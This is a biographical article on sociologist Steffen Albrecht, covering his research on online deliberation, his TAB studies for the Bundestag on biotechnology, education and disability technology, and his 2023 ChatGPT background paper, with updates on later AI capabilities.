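# Steffen Albrecht: sociologist and technology assessor at the German Bundestag's TAB

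## Who is Steffen Albrecht, and what did Albrecht research before joining the TAB?

Steffen Albrecht is a German sociologist who works at the Office of Technology Assessment at the German Bundestag (TAB) in Berlin. He has written or co-written TAB studies on biotechnology, digital education, online participation and language models, among them the office's 2023 paper on ChatGPT. Before that he studied political discussion on the internet, first at a university in Hamburg and later in Dresden and Berlin. (A physicist and a machine-learning researcher publish under the same name, and at least one publication database mixes up their papers.)

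Technology assessment (TA) is research on the possible benefits, risks and social effects of a technology, usually meant to inform political decisions. The TAB is an independent scientific office that has advised the German parliament, the Bundestag, since 1990. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) runs the TAB. In a 2024 book chapter, Albrecht writes that technology assessors should look at opportunities and risks with as few preconceptions as possible and act as an "honest broker" between the parties, a phrase Albrecht takes from the political scientist Roger Pielke. They should also counter hype and people who want to claim a technology for their own side.

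### Education and posts

Albrecht earned his doctorate at the Technical University of Hamburg-Harburg, where the doctoral committee accepted his thesis in December 2008. A contact note from 2005 lists him in the university's unit for technology assessment and technology design, so he was working among technology assessors well before he joined the TAB.

According to the author note in *Reflexionsspiele* (2010), the book version of his thesis, Albrecht was simultaneously a research associate at the Media Centre of TU Dresden and project leader for political communication and online research at Zebralog, a Berlin firm that organises citizen participation. The note gives no dates for either post. ITAS now lists him as a research associate at the TAB. He was publishing with the office by 2015, because TAB's English-language list of his publications starts with a study of synthetic biology from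 that year. The exact date of his move and the places where he took his first degree are undocumented.

### Deliberative democracy

Much of Albrecht's early research deals with a single theory, deliberative democracy. Its supporters, above all the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, think a decision's legitimacy depends on open, reasoned public debate beforehand as well as on a majority vote. Albrecht describes public debate in this theory as the link between everyday life and the highly specialised business of political decision-making. People argue in public about problems from their daily lives, and the arguments reach those who decide. This should make the decisions more legitimate and more rational.

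All of this depends on how people talk to each other. According to Habermas, anyone who seriously asserts something also claims that it is true, that saying it is appropriate by shared norms, and that they mean it. Listeners can challenge any of these claims, and the speaker then owes them reasons. A proper discourse therefore needs participants who are sincere and have equal chances to speak. Albrecht stresses that the theory treats such conditions as necessary. If a discussion violates them and still has the good effects, the theory is wrong somewhere, or at least incomplete.

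### The debates in Hamburg and Bologna

The research grew out of DEMOS, an EU-funded project that began in 2000 to build an online platform for citizen participation. The project involved developing software, but the harder task was finding a way for a large number of people to discuss a political problem constructively. The result also had to convince both the politicians, who were very sceptical at the start, and the citizens, who doubted to the end that the exercise was credible. Albrecht concedes that the original vision owed a lot to the internet euphoria of the time, but he thinks the question about method was still a good one after the euphoria had gone.

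The DEMOS team based the design of its debates on Habermas's theory. It wrote rules of procedure, built web tools to go with them, and ran two real debates, which Albrecht dates to the winter of 2001/2002. The Hamburg debate lasted four weeks and the Bologna debate six. A 2003 conference paper by Albrecht and three colleagues deals with an online consultation about growth in Hamburg, most likely the same Hamburg debate.

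Both debates attracted many participants, who contributed fairly steadily, stayed respectful and made interesting policy suggestions. Politicians and participants were very positive, apart from criticism of particular points. This seems to support Habermas, but not strongly, because turnout, respectful discussion and a warm reception do not show that any decision became more rational, and some of the published evaluation came from people who had worked on the project.

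Albrecht had a different doubt. Participant observation, in which the researcher follows a group from the inside, suggested that people in the Hamburg debate were not talking as the theory requires. Some wrote far more than others, and some played with language and invented identities, at times quite openly, which Albrecht calls "insincerity" (quotation marks in the original). The Italian moderators reported both from Bologna as well. So the debates had turned out well even though two of the conditions for a good debate were missing.

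A defender of Habermas could reply that the rule requires equal chances to speak, not equal amounts of speech, so a forum where anybody may post but a few people post constantly could still satisfy it. The playfulness is harder to explain away, because sincerity depends on what people actually do, whatever the rules allow.

Albrecht examined this inequality in "Whose voice is heard in online deliberation?", a 2006 article in the journal *Information, Communication & Society*. Online deliberation is organised political discussion on the internet in which citizens exchange arguments on a public question. The article's subtitle names both participation, meaning who writes, and representation, meaning whose views get into the debate. The two differ because a few frequent writers might speak for many silent people or only for themselves.

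Researchers in this field also distinguish unequal access, where some groups never reach the forum at all, from unequal voice among the people who do. They cite Albrecht's article on unequal voice, as evidence that a few very active users often dominate online discussions. That is bad news for optimists who expected the internet to give everyone an equal say. But the Hamburg debate doesn't suit the sceptics either. Habermas himself suspected that the internet breaks up the public into fragments, at least in liberal states, and here a large group of people kept up a common and civil discussion for weeks. (One organised forum cannot settle what the internet does to the public as a whole, of course. People who sign up for a debate with rules have already agreed to share a room.)

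### Networks of messages and election weblogs

A few people may dominate a discussion because they are the kind of people who write a lot. The discussion itself may also produce the inequality, for example because a message that gets replies is easier to notice and so gets more replies. Studying the second possibility requires a model of the discussion as well as of the people in it, and Albrecht's colleagues in Hamburg were working on one.

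In a 2005 chapter, Albrecht, Maren Lübcke, Thomas Malsch and Christoph Schlieder compared communication-oriented modelling, which Malsch and Schlieder had proposed a year earlier, with the standard tool, social network analysis. Social network analysis usually treats people as the points of a network and draws lines between those who are in contact. In communication-oriented modelling, the points are messages, and a line connects two messages when one refers to the other. Leaving people out of the network suits online debates, where every message is on record but its writer may be using an invented name. The chapter was about scalability, or what happens to such models as the number of messages and participants grows.

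Weblogs were an obvious place to try this out. Unlike a forum, which has an organiser and a single address, a discussion among weblogs is scattered over many sites, and the links and references between posts are often the best trace of it. Albrecht, Lübcke and colleagues (2005) studied weblogs during that year's Bundestag election campaign and published a first research note, "Hier entsteht eine neue Internetpräsenz" (roughly "A new website is under construction here"), named after a notice Germans knew from unfinished web pages.

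The team planned to analyse posts, comments and linked pages to find out how far bloggers relied on material from the mass media and how far on each other. It also wanted to compare the rise and fall of topics in the weblogs with the topics of the wider public debate. The project was set against a worry about "cyberbalkanization", the process by which internet users shut themselves off from information and opinions that contradict their own. For the journal article that followed, *Weblog campaigning in the German Bundestag election 2005* (2007), the researchers analysed 317 campaign weblogs and asked how campaigners and others used them and what effect they had on a political field that the media already shaped.

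### *Reflexionsspiele*: debates as games

Albrecht's doctoral thesis goes back to the puzzle from Hamburg. Albrecht finished it in spring 2008, and it came out in June 2010 as a 372-page book, *Reflexionsspiele* ("games of reflection"), which is free to read online. The cover shows Bruegel's painting *Children's Games*.

Habermas has an answer to the puzzle, which Albrecht rejects at some length. Habermas calls his model of a society held together purely by communication a fiction, and he treats the gap between model and reality as unavoidable friction. If so, no observation of a real debate could count against the theory. Albrecht cites the historian Peter Schöttler, who thinks Habermas's notion of discourse is an ideal people can strive for but does not open up any empirical research.

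Albrecht doesn't accept this. Habermas offers the theory as a standard for judging real debates, and it rests on assumptions about how communication works in practice. Its main point is that communication holds societies together, and calling that communication fictional would mean abandoning this point. The objection seems right as far as it goes, but an ideal can be a useful standard even if nobody ever meets it. Albrecht therefore needs the stronger claim that the theory also explains why debates have good effects, and the Hamburg experience casts doubt on that claim.

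Online forums are a fair place to examine it because they should favour the theory. Albrecht cites a 2002 comparison by Hurrelmann and colleagues, who concluded that internet forums with strict enough rules can secure far more deliberation than physical meetings, but are worse at reaching binding decisions. If the features Habermas describes do not appear in a well-organised online debate, they seem unlikely to appear elsewhere.

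Albrecht compared nine online political discussions from DEMOS, Information Renaissance (an American organisation that ran online dialogues on public policy) and FUTURUM (the European Union's web forum on the EU's future). Most researchers at the time wanted to know whether online debates were deliberative, or how deliberative they were. Albrecht instead asked what we could learn about deliberation from such debates.

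He does not present this as a test in the strict sense. Following the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, he treats Habermas's theory as a research programme with a "hard core" of interlocking assumptions, which a single study can neither prove nor refute. It can only shake them more or less strongly. The study is therefore exploratory. Albrecht looked at who took part and how much, at the topics, and at the patterns in which contributions followed one another, using content analysis and a statistical analysis of the sequence of events. For the unequal participation he considered three explanations:

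- there are different types of participant, and some types write more
- feedback reinforces itself, so that active people become more active
- participants take on different roles in the course of the discussion

These explanations have different practical consequences. If the cause is the type of participant, an organiser has to recruit other people. If it is feedback, changing the software might help, for instance by making neglected contributions easier to find. And if a discussion needs different roles to work, some inequality may do no harm, and trying to remove it could make the debate worse.

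After the empirical part, Albrecht applies other theories to the same material. He considers discourses as structures of knowledge, following Michel Foucault; as social fields, following Pierre Bourdieu; and as interactions. His own proposal is the "game of reflection". The publisher's summary of *Reflexionsspiele* presents the term as a new account of how discursive communication relates to its effects. The Hamburg debate suggests how to understand it. A game still works when players take on roles, bluff and put in very different amounts of effort. Participants in a political debate might likewise try out positions they do not sincerely hold, and everyone could still end up thinking harder about the question. On this reading, reflection comes from the interplay between contributions and doesn't require every contributor to behave ideally.

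The idea is attractive and explains the puzzle better than friction does, but it is unclear how far it extends. The nine discussions were organised events from the early years of the web, and their hosts wanted them to succeed. Playing with identities in such a forum is very different from running fake accounts to mislead voters, and a theory that allows for insincerity needs a way to distinguish the two.

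The publisher's page for Albrecht's book lists two reviews, both from 2010. Peter Kusenberg wrote one in the magazine *konkret*, and the other appeared on pw-portal.de, a review site for political science.

Albrecht's other publications from around this time are more practical, which fits the posts in Dresden and at Zebralog. In 2010 Albrecht published on students' use of social software, such as blogs, wikis and networking sites. A 2012 paper deals with e-consultations, in which a public authority invites comments on a plan or draft online.

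### The office Albrecht joined

The Bundestag, rather than TAB's researchers, chooses the topics TAB studies. According to TAB's *About us* page, any Bundestag committee or parliamentary group can propose a topic, and TAB then comments on whether a study is feasible and how it might proceed. The TA rapporteurs, one member of parliament from each parliamentary group, agree on the topics by consensus, and the committee responsible for technology assessment makes the final decision. For the studies described here, this was the Committee for Education, Research and Technology Assessment. In the current parliament, it is the Committee on Research, Technology, Space and Technology Assessment.

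A project team at the TAB then reviews the research, talks to experts and interest groups, and often commissions reports from outside specialists. The rapporteurs comment on the final report and recommend whether the committee should approve and publish it. Politicians therefore have a say at the start and end of a study, but in between, neither KIT nor the Bundestag may tell the staff how to do their work. Because studies require consensus, all the parliamentary groups have asked for them, which makes it harder for one group to dismiss the result as the other side's report.

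The office has completed more than 200 projects in this way, and KIT's current contract to run it lasts until August 2028. Public dialogue is one of the office's tasks, so Albrecht could continue working on his earlier subject there. In 2017 he co-wrote a TAB briefing on online citizen participation in the work of parliament.

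## What has Albrecht studied at the TAB besides AI?

Albrecht's starting date at the TAB is undocumented, but he was at ITAS by June 2014, when he gave a talk titled *Responsible Research Implementieren* (roughly "Putting responsible research into practice"). The first study on the TAB's list of his English publications began in 2011, so he may have joined it partway through. He is a research associate and also manages a project on technology for people with disabilities.

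Albrecht, a sociologist who had studied web forums, went on to write for the Bundestag about artificial biological systems, tests on embryos and changes to human genes. The way the TAB works explains why several of his subjects are so far from online debate.

### How a TAB study comes about

Parliament chooses the topics, so the staff cannot always stay in their own fields. They do help shape the studies, because the office also suggests aims, contents and methods when it comments on a proposal. By July 2024 the TA rapporteurs had chosen twelve new topics, which make up the work programme into 2026, according to the office's activity report, TAB (2026).

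The TAB has ten researchers and a yearly budget of about €2.6 million, which also pays for partner institutes and outside experts, according to KIT's press release *Technikfolgenabschätzung* (2023). Ten people cannot know enough about nuclear fusion, forestry and gene editing, so they commission expert reports, and a large part of their job is judging and combining them.

Albrecht has worked on a project about digital technologies that help people with disabilities. In April 2017 he and his colleague Katrin Gerlinger were the contacts for *Potenziale von mobilem Internet und digitalen Technologien für die bessere Teilhabe*, the TAB's call for bids to write an outside report. They wanted case studies of these technologies, including cases that had gone badly. Bidders had to suggest and justify their own examples, but the TAB had to agree to the final selection. Applications were due by 15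 May and the report by 31 October, though the timetable depended on the Bundestag placing the order in time. The fee covered about four months of one person's work, with focus groups costed separately.

The rapporteurs stay involved throughout. According to the office's newsletter, TAB (2018), their duties include deciding on proposals for outside reports, checking interim and final reports, and monitoring deadlines and spending. The staff take no instructions from the Bundestag, but politicians have some say over whose expertise the office pays for.

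Once the committee has accepted the final report, the Bundestag publishes it as a printed paper. The TAB usually adds a four-page summary, the TAB-Fokus. Specialist committees can take up the report, and the parliamentary groups can debate it in the full chamber.

According to KIT, the groups must reach consensus to accept a report, just as they must to choose a topic. In principle, a group that dislikes a report could delay it, which presumably gives the authors a reason to word their policy options carefully. Stephan Albani, a physicist who became rapporteur for the conservative CDU/CSU group in 2018, told the TAB newsletter that he would check reports very carefully for neutrality and method, because they also recommend political action.

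### Synthetic biology

Synthetic biology combines molecular biology with engineering. Its practitioners try to control and design how cells behave, and to build biological systems from separate components. In the 2014 talk, Albrecht called the field young and vaguely defined. Its supporters promised the malaria drug artemisinin, fuels, and organisms that would do useful work in the environment. Others worried about accidents, misuse, patents and ethics.

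The talk was about SYNENERGENE, an EU-funded project on the responsible development of the field. Albrecht belonged to the ITAS team that coordinated it, together with Christopher Coenen and Harald König, according to SYNENERGENE. The project tried to bring together scientists, companies, civil society groups, journalists and policymakers. Albrecht asked how a large number of such different people could be brought to learn from each other, and how the effect could reach beyond those who took part. The DEMOS team had faced much the same problem in Hamburg. (Zebralog, the participation firm where he had worked, appears in his diagram of the project.)

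Albrecht looked for an answer in the learning theorist Etienne Wenger's concept of "communities of practice". These are groups whose members learn informally by working on something together and gradually building up shared tools and habits. Members exchange their different perspectives, in principle as equals, without anyone acting as the teacher.

In his interim assessment of SYNENERGENE, Albrecht found that participants exchanged perspectives as intended, but that this did not lead directly to learning. Distance made it harder for the partners to engage with each other, and it was still unclear whether the project could reach the wider public. The Hamburg debate, by contrast, had gone well even though some participants ignored the rules of good discussion.

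The TAB's own study of the field had a more conventional purpose. In its call for experts, *»Synthetische Biologie«*, the office said that the committee wanted information for forward-looking policy, and described synthetic biology as a typical "Hope, Hype and Fear" technology. Arnold Sauter was the first of the report's six authors and Albrecht the second. The report appeared in November 2015, and the Bundestag published it as a parliamentary paper in January 2016.

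The field's vague boundaries were a problem for this study too, because it is hard to assess what a technology may do without knowing what belongs to it. In *Synthetic biology*, the short version of the report, Sauter, Albrecht and colleagues (2015) write that the possible impacts are inherently difficult to examine and discuss, and they connect this with how hard the subject is for non-experts to understand.

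They nevertheless arrive at six fields of action, mainly for research policy. Sauter, Albrecht and colleagues, in *TAB report on 'Synthetic biology'*, list among them:

- research funding and research on biosafety
- a role for outside groups in deciding what scientists should study
- citizen science, in which amateurs take part in research
- "dual use", meaning knowledge that can serve both peaceful and harmful ends
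- intellectual property

One chapter deals with do-it-yourself biology, which people pursue outside universities and companies. The TAB had this chapter translated into English. All six authors signed it, so Albrecht's share is unclear, but it is the part closest to his earlier interests. The summary stresses the debate about whether synthetic biology is useful and desirable, and the public's demand for real participation in research. Amateur biologists participate by doing the research themselves, which also makes safety harder to ensure, since rules written for professional laboratories may not cover them.

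### Digital media in education

The education study is closer to Albrecht's academic work, which had included a publication on students' use of social software. The committee itself proposed the topic. Albrecht wrote the 280-page final report, *Digital media in education* (2016), with Christoph Revermann, who was the TAB's deputy head before he retired. The report mainly brings together existing research on how people use digital media in education, and with what consequences.

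The study covered how growing up with digital media changes children and teenagers, what schools, vocational training and universities should teach as a result, and what the technology can contribute to the teaching. It also covered the legal framework and the equipment.

TAB's project summary *Digital media in education* says that digital media have "massive potential". It says they can enrich existing teaching methods, motivate students, free learning from fixed times and places, and promote equal opportunity. According to the summary, they are most worthwhile if students learn substantially better with them, but there was surprisingly little evidence on whether students do. There were still relatively few social science studies, and they differed in their research questions and in what they measured. For universities, there weren't even enough data on how much students used digital media.

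So the potential was largely theoretical, and much less of it had been demonstrated. Albrecht and Revermann wanted researchers to study how teachers and students use digital media, not only how much. This matters for policy because amounts are easy to count and to promise, as when a minister announces a number of tablets. But whether a class learns more from them depends on what the teacher does with them, which a count of devices or hours doesn't measure. Albrecht and Revermann also suggested regular monitoring of the education system that would record the use of digital media, as other countries had done with useful results.

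They also argued that digital media add to older media rather than replace them, and allow more interaction and collaboration. This always means that students have to organise more of their own learning and that teachers have more planning to do, which counts against the expectation that software will save teachers time. It could also conflict with the promise of equal opportunity, since students who are already good at organising themselves may benefit most. Albrecht's 2006 article on online debates had raised a related problem, that people who all have access to a forum may still use it very unequally.

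The practical needs included up-to-date equipment and networks in schools, and platforms for open educational resources, which are teaching materials that anyone may freely use and usually adapt. One question was whether the German states' education portals could serve as these platforms for schools. Somebody would also have to sort out licences, check quality and label the material so that teachers could find it.

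The authors recommend spending on infrastructure although they concede that evidence on learning is thin. The spending is partly justified because digital media are a subject of teaching as well as a tool for it. In a newsletter article on the study, hosted by ITAS, the authors call media literacy one of the most important skills today and note that children use digital media every day from an early age. Schools need working computers to teach that skill, even if computers don't improve learning in mathematics. This justifies a decent basic level of equipment, but justifying a screen in every lesson would still require better evidence on learning.

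The committee discussed the report at a public meeting on 8 June 2016, according to TAB's news item *Digital media in education* (2016). The report's policy options concerned teachers' skills, institutional conditions, law, technology and research. The timing was good, because the education ministers of the German states had made "education in the digital world" their main theme for that year. The states would have to act, since schools in Germany are mostly their responsibility and not the Bundestag's.

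### Online participation in the Bundestag's work

Britta Oertel, of the TAB's partner institute IZT, wrote a 2017 study on online citizen participation with Carolin Kahlisch and Albrecht. The Bundestag commissioned the study and was also its subject. It followed TAB work on electronic petitions, which had produced books in 2009 and 2013. The study came out as a book in 2018, with a subtitle that places the Bundestag's online offers "between experiment and formal participation", according to the TAB's book list.

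The distinction in the subtitle matters for judging such offers because formal participation gives citizens a right and imposes a duty on parliament. For example, people in Germany have a constitutional right to submit a petition, and the Bundestag has to deal with it. An experiment, such as a forum that a committee opens for a few months, carries no such duty. The organisers can try out new methods more freely, but members of parliament can ignore the results.

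Albrecht's earlier research suggests why this would be a serious weakness. Deliberative democracy depends on arguments reaching the people who decide, so a forum might be lively and polite, as the Hamburg debate was, and still fail as participation if no committee reads the result. Petitions reliably reach the parliament, but they can fail in the opposite way, because people can sign one without exchanging arguments with anyone who disagrees.

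### Embryo testing and genome editing

Albrecht returned to biotechnology with two monitoring projects. In such projects, the TAB tracks aspects of a field over time, such as the state of research, the law and the situation in other countries.

In 2019 he and Katrin Grüber published a briefing on the state and development of pre-implantation genetic diagnosis. Doctors using this procedure test embryos from artificial fertilisation for genetic conditions before transferring one to the womb. The TAB had compared the practice and regulation of several countries in a 2004 book, when Germany was still debating whether to permit the procedure. German law has allowed it since 2011 in exceptional cases, chiefly when the parents' genes carry a high risk of a serious hereditary disease, so by 2019 there was some practice in Germany to examine.

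Albrecht was responsible for the TAB's project on human genome editing, the targeted alteration of human DNA, by December 2018, when the TAB newsletter listed it under his name. A few weeks earlier, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui had announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Albrecht wrote the briefing on the subject with Harald König and Arnold Sauter, who had both worked on the synthetic biology report. It appeared in September 2021.

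Many couples who might want an edited embryo could instead have doctors test their embryos and choose an unaffected one, so the medical case for editing embryos is strongest where testing cannot help. Editing a patient's body cells differs from editing an embryo because the patient's children do not inherit the change.

### Digital technology for people with disabilities

Albrecht's longest TAB project is about how the mobile internet and other networked technologies can help people with disabilities take part in society. It started in 2017, and TAB's *Potentials of mobile Internet and digital technologies for a better participation* lists him as project manager and Gerlinger as the other team member.

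The TAB examined technology for disabled people at work in 2009 and found that many devices could in theory remove barriers, but few people used them. It concluded that enthusiasm for technology drove much of the research, and that rehabilitation often served to show off a technique that nobody would use in daily life. It also found that the relationship between developers, users and the bodies that paid was complicated, and that ordinary market forces largely failed. The 2017 call for bids repeats these findings at length, and they seem to have shaped the new study.

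Albrecht and Gerlinger moved the focus from work to everyday life and leisure, including dealings with public authorities and political participation. They also added cognitive and mental impairments to the physical and sensory ones. The project covers both personal aids and changes to the surroundings. Examples include Wheelmap, an online map of wheelchair-accessible places, and apps that provide audio description and subtitles in cinemas or help people with speech impairments communicate.

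In its call for bids, TAB asked who provides a device, who updates it and who pays for it, what it demands of its users, how many people have heard of it, and what happens to users' data, as well as whether it works. These are sensible questions after the findings of 2009, since an app that does everything its developers promised can still be useless three years later if its grant has run out.

The project has drawn on three outside reports, which cover case studies from everyday life, the conditions under which innovations succeed, and the law and public funding. People with disabilities were the main authors of all three, as "experts by lived experience". This goes further than the usual practice of interviewing those affected, because the authors also decide what counts as a problem and how to describe it. Whom they represent is still an open question, since a blind author may know little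 about the barriers that someone with a learning disability faces. Albrecht's earlier distinction between taking part and being represented applies here too.

The project has taken far longer than the education study, which was finished within two years. The TAB planned to have the case studies by October 2017 and to start the other two reports that autumn. Its project page later gave the last quarter of 2025 as the date for the final report, but in May 2026 the activity report still listed the study among those to be completed that year. The early federal election explains only a little of the delay, since the rapporteurs' monthly meetings resumed in September 2025. Phones and apps change quickly, so some of the cases may be out of date by the time the Bundestag reads about them, though the questions about maintenance and money should stay relevant longer.

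The activity report does not name the researchers who worked on each project, so the disability study is Albrecht's only documented TAB project outside AI from 2024 to 2026.

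## What did Albrecht tell the Bundestag about ChatGPT in 2023?

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by early February 2023 about 100 million people a month were using it. That month the TA rapporteurs asked the TAB for a paper on the system. The committee published it on 21 April, five days before a public session on the same subject. *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht 2023) explains how such systems work, what they do well and badly, and what might happen if companies, doctors, journalists, public authorities and schools use them. Albrecht is the sole author of the paper, which is number 26 in the TAB's series of background papers.

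### A paper written in under three months

TAB studies usually draw on outside reports, but there was no time to commission any for this one. Albrecht relied mostly on reading. He also drew on two online workshops, one on 1 February with ITAS staff and one on 15 March with colleagues from EPTA, a network of European offices that advise parliaments on technology. With few exceptions, he stopped collecting information on 24 March, ten days after OpenAI had presented its next model, GPT-4.

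There was still little research on ChatGPT outside computer science, so Albrecht used social networks and online media more than the TAB normally does. He compares this to crowdsourcing. He cared more about quickly gathering many experiences and critical questions than about settled scientific evidence. He is open about the method's weaknesses. When he quotes pupils from a press report, for instance, he warns that these are anecdotes that journalists picked for their own reasons.

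He also offered no policy options, because the technology was so new and changing so fast. In his summary for EPTA, *ChatGPT and other computational models of language processing* (2023), Albrecht gives the aim as compiling sound information and identifying questions for further monitoring and debate. He also wanted to look past the hype. Hype gets people talking about a technology, but it raises expectations that end in disappointment, as with voice assistants like Alexa, and it can distract from the conditions under which companies develop the technology.

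A list of questions is less useful to a committee than a list of options, but detailed options written in March 2023 might have been out of date before anyone voted on them.

### The committee session of 26 April

The paper was the basis for the committee's discussion, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023). The Bundestag's agenda, *Tagesordnung* (2023), lists Albrecht as one of seven experts. The others were Dirk Engling of the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association; Kristian Kersting of TU Darmstadt; Tina Klüwer and Rasmus Rothe of the KI Bundesverband, the German AI association; Judith Simon of the University of Hamburg; and Doris Weßels of the Kiel University of Applied Sciences. Each of the six parliamentary groups had a rapporteur for the session.

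Members of parliament had already come across ChatGPT in their own work. The federal research ministry had used it to answer a written question from Nicole Gohlke of the Left party, and admitted this only afterwards.

TAB's events page offers a recording of the session, but no minutes have turned up of what Albrecht, the other experts and the politicians said. Some of the experts also sent written statements. In *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT*, Klüwer (2023) began by explaining that "artificial intelligence" is a collective term for methods that have changed repeatedly over the decades. In *Expertengespräch ChatGPT*, Rothe told the committee that language models had been powerful for some time, and that ChatGPT's simple chat window had made them widely available. He called this a turning point and predicted exponential improvements.

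Albrecht was more doubtful about the improvements. He questioned whether to keep enlarging the models up to the technical or financial limit, because their weaknesses persisted and he did not expect enough progress to justify the resources. Progress since then has been closer to Rothe's forecast, whether or not it was worth the resources.

People outside parliament also read the paper. *Textgenerierende KI und gute wissenschaftliche Praxis* (2023), an article in a German library journal, introduced the paper alongside the German Ethics Council's opinion on AI.

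### How ChatGPT works

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT is an artificial neural network, which consists of many mathematical functions arranged in layers, with each layer passing its results to the next. The weights in these calculations are the model's parameters. The computer turns a user's text into numbers, runs them through the layers and produces one word. It repeats this until the answer is complete.

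Albrecht traces the breakthrough to the transformer, a type of network that researchers at Google presented in 2017. Older networks worked through a text in sequence, but a transformer can process a whole sentence or paragraph at once, so it picks up connections between words that are far apart. It also makes better use of chips that calculate in parallel, which let developers train much larger models on much more text.

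The training has two phases. In the first, the model learns to continue a text as a person might, much like autocomplete on a phone. This requires no labelled data. OpenAI used web pages, including pages linked to in forums such as Reddit, along with digitised books and Wikipedia articles, all from before the autumn of 2021. It treated these sources as basically equal and did not grade them for reliability, which partly explains why the system gets facts wrong.

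In the second phase, people wrote sample answers and compared answers the system had produced. OpenAI used their ratings to build another model, which it used to train the system itself. This made the system good at conversation and discouraged unwanted answers. Albrecht stresses how much human work both phases need, most of it unpaid or badly paid. Workers in Kenya, for example, earned very little for reading disturbing texts so that OpenAI could build a filter.

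In the paper's summary, Albrecht mistakenly gives GPT-3's figures for the model behind ChatGPT. He writes that it has 175 billion parameters and learned from 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), numbers OpenAI published for GPT-3 in 2020. In his technical chapter, he gives these numbers for GPT-3 and explains that ChatGPT uses a later family of models, GPT-3.5, for which he gives no size. The error does not affect his argument, but it will mislead anyone who reads only the summary.

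### Strengths and limits, then and now

Albrecht was impressed by the range of things these systems could do in April 2023. They could summarise, translate and restyle a text, write a new one, produce program code and follow a conversation over several turns. They could also work out from an ordinary sentence what the user wanted, which he thought might make them an easy way to operate other, more complicated computer systems.

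Some of the limits he describes have held up better than others. Logic and mathematics were an obvious weakness at the time. For example, ChatGPT answered that ten kilograms of iron weigh more than ten kilograms of feathers. Albrecht reports two views of why it made such mistakes. Some researchers thought the models only put words together according to statistical patterns, without regard to meaning, and the linguist Emily Bender and her colleagues called them "stochastic parrots". Others thought that models gained a kind of understanding as they grew, and that larger ones would be able to do more. In the chapter on limits, Albrecht leans towards the sceptics and writes that the systems cannot develop a human kind of understanding of whether their answers are right.

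Mathematics is no longer an obvious weakness of the leading models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, according to "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (QbitAI, September 2026). Two months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was written so that a computer could check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026). People can still argue about whether Claude understands numbers, but that argument no longer helps predict which problems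 such a system will fail at.

Invented facts have been harder to get rid of. In 2023 ChatGPT made up statements and references to support them. Experts called this hallucination. Albrecht cites Bergstrom, who objected that the word treats a result of how developers designed the models as an illness. Albrecht suggests "fabulating" instead. He also cites Bergstrom's view that only new approaches in AI research could solve the problem.

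Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly ("OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026). A month earlier, the firm had put the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4% ("Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1..."). So a model can mostly avoid guessing, but users still cannot count on a leading model to do so.

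Albrecht concluded from these limits that ChatGPT can be used responsibly only where users can judge the quality of the result, or where factual accuracy matters less. For the same reason, he thinks nobody can weigh its benefits and risks in general, only for a specific use. In one of his examples, programmers can check code fairly easily, so invented answers cause them little trouble. In another, the Bavarian public broadcaster tried to have GPT-3 write information boxes on climate change, but staff found it quicker to research and write the whole text themselves than to check the machine's version.

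### A chatbot for people with mental health problems

One of the scenarios Albrecht works through for such uses is mental health. Chatbots for people with psychological problems existed before ChatGPT. Most followed fixed rules or had been trained for this one purpose, and they helped patients in therapy with exercises or kept track of symptoms. People could also use free apps in place of a diagnosis and therapy. In a third arrangement, the chatbot only suggests wording to a therapist or another helper, who talks to the patient.

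A chatbot can reach people who live far from a therapist. Some people may find it easier to confide in a machine, especially if doctors have made them feel ashamed before. It might also ease the shortage of therapy places a little, although the Ethics Council feared that health services could then cut back on professional care.

Albrecht found studies of some rule-based chatbots, such as Woebot, but very little on language models. In one online community where people with mental health problems support each other, researchers tried out automatically written replies, which humans checked before sending. Participants found the replies empathetic, and other evidence suggested that they rated such replies above those that people had written alone. The result therefore supports using such a tool to assist helpers, but it provides little evidence about a chatbot that someone in a crisis uses alone.

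GPT-3 once recommended suicide. Albrecht writes that developers have since improved the safeguards, but that nobody can control exactly what the model will tell a vulnerable person, because it works with probabilities. Its elegant language can also hide its lack of expertise. If a user is in acute danger, somebody around them has to be able to step in, but an app by itself has no connection to the user's social environment.

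Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output uncritically and act on it, makes all of this worse. It is strongest when people cannot see how the machine arrived at its output. Albrecht expects it to be strong with ChatGPT because the system is opaque, writes well and is famous. He applies the idea to users, but it also threatens the safer arrangement, because a volunteer who has approved fifty sensible replies may not read the next one carefully enough to catch a mistake.

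Albrecht's last objection is that developers point to the lack of therapy places and offer a chatbot as the solution. He would start with the needs of the people concerned and ask why mental illness has increased. Technology may turn out to be one of the causes of stress. That question is a good one for a parliament, which can influence working conditions and health budgets, but it doesn't help someone who has been on a waiting list for months. A supervised chatbot might be better than nothing for that person.

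### Schools and unequal users

The rapporteurs had asked about ChatGPT in general, but Albrecht gives education its own chapter because schools and universities were debating the system more intensely than anyone else. The main concern was written work. Teachers cannot observe thinking directly, so they use a pupil's text as evidence of it, and with ChatGPT a text is no longer good evidence. Detection software did not work reliably, and a ban would have been almost impossible to enforce. Albrecht lists other options, such as allowing the tool openly, having students document how they worked, or adding an oral exam.

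He is fairly relaxed about pupils who might stop learning to write. Teachers can motivate them, he argues, and most learners see why the steps are necessary. He adds that handing in ChatGPT's text unread was a poor strategy anyway, because it contained so many errors. This second argument was weak even then, since it depended on the system staying bad, and ChatGPT had already passed standardised exams in medicine, law and computer science. (It did fail the Bavarian school-leaving exam.)

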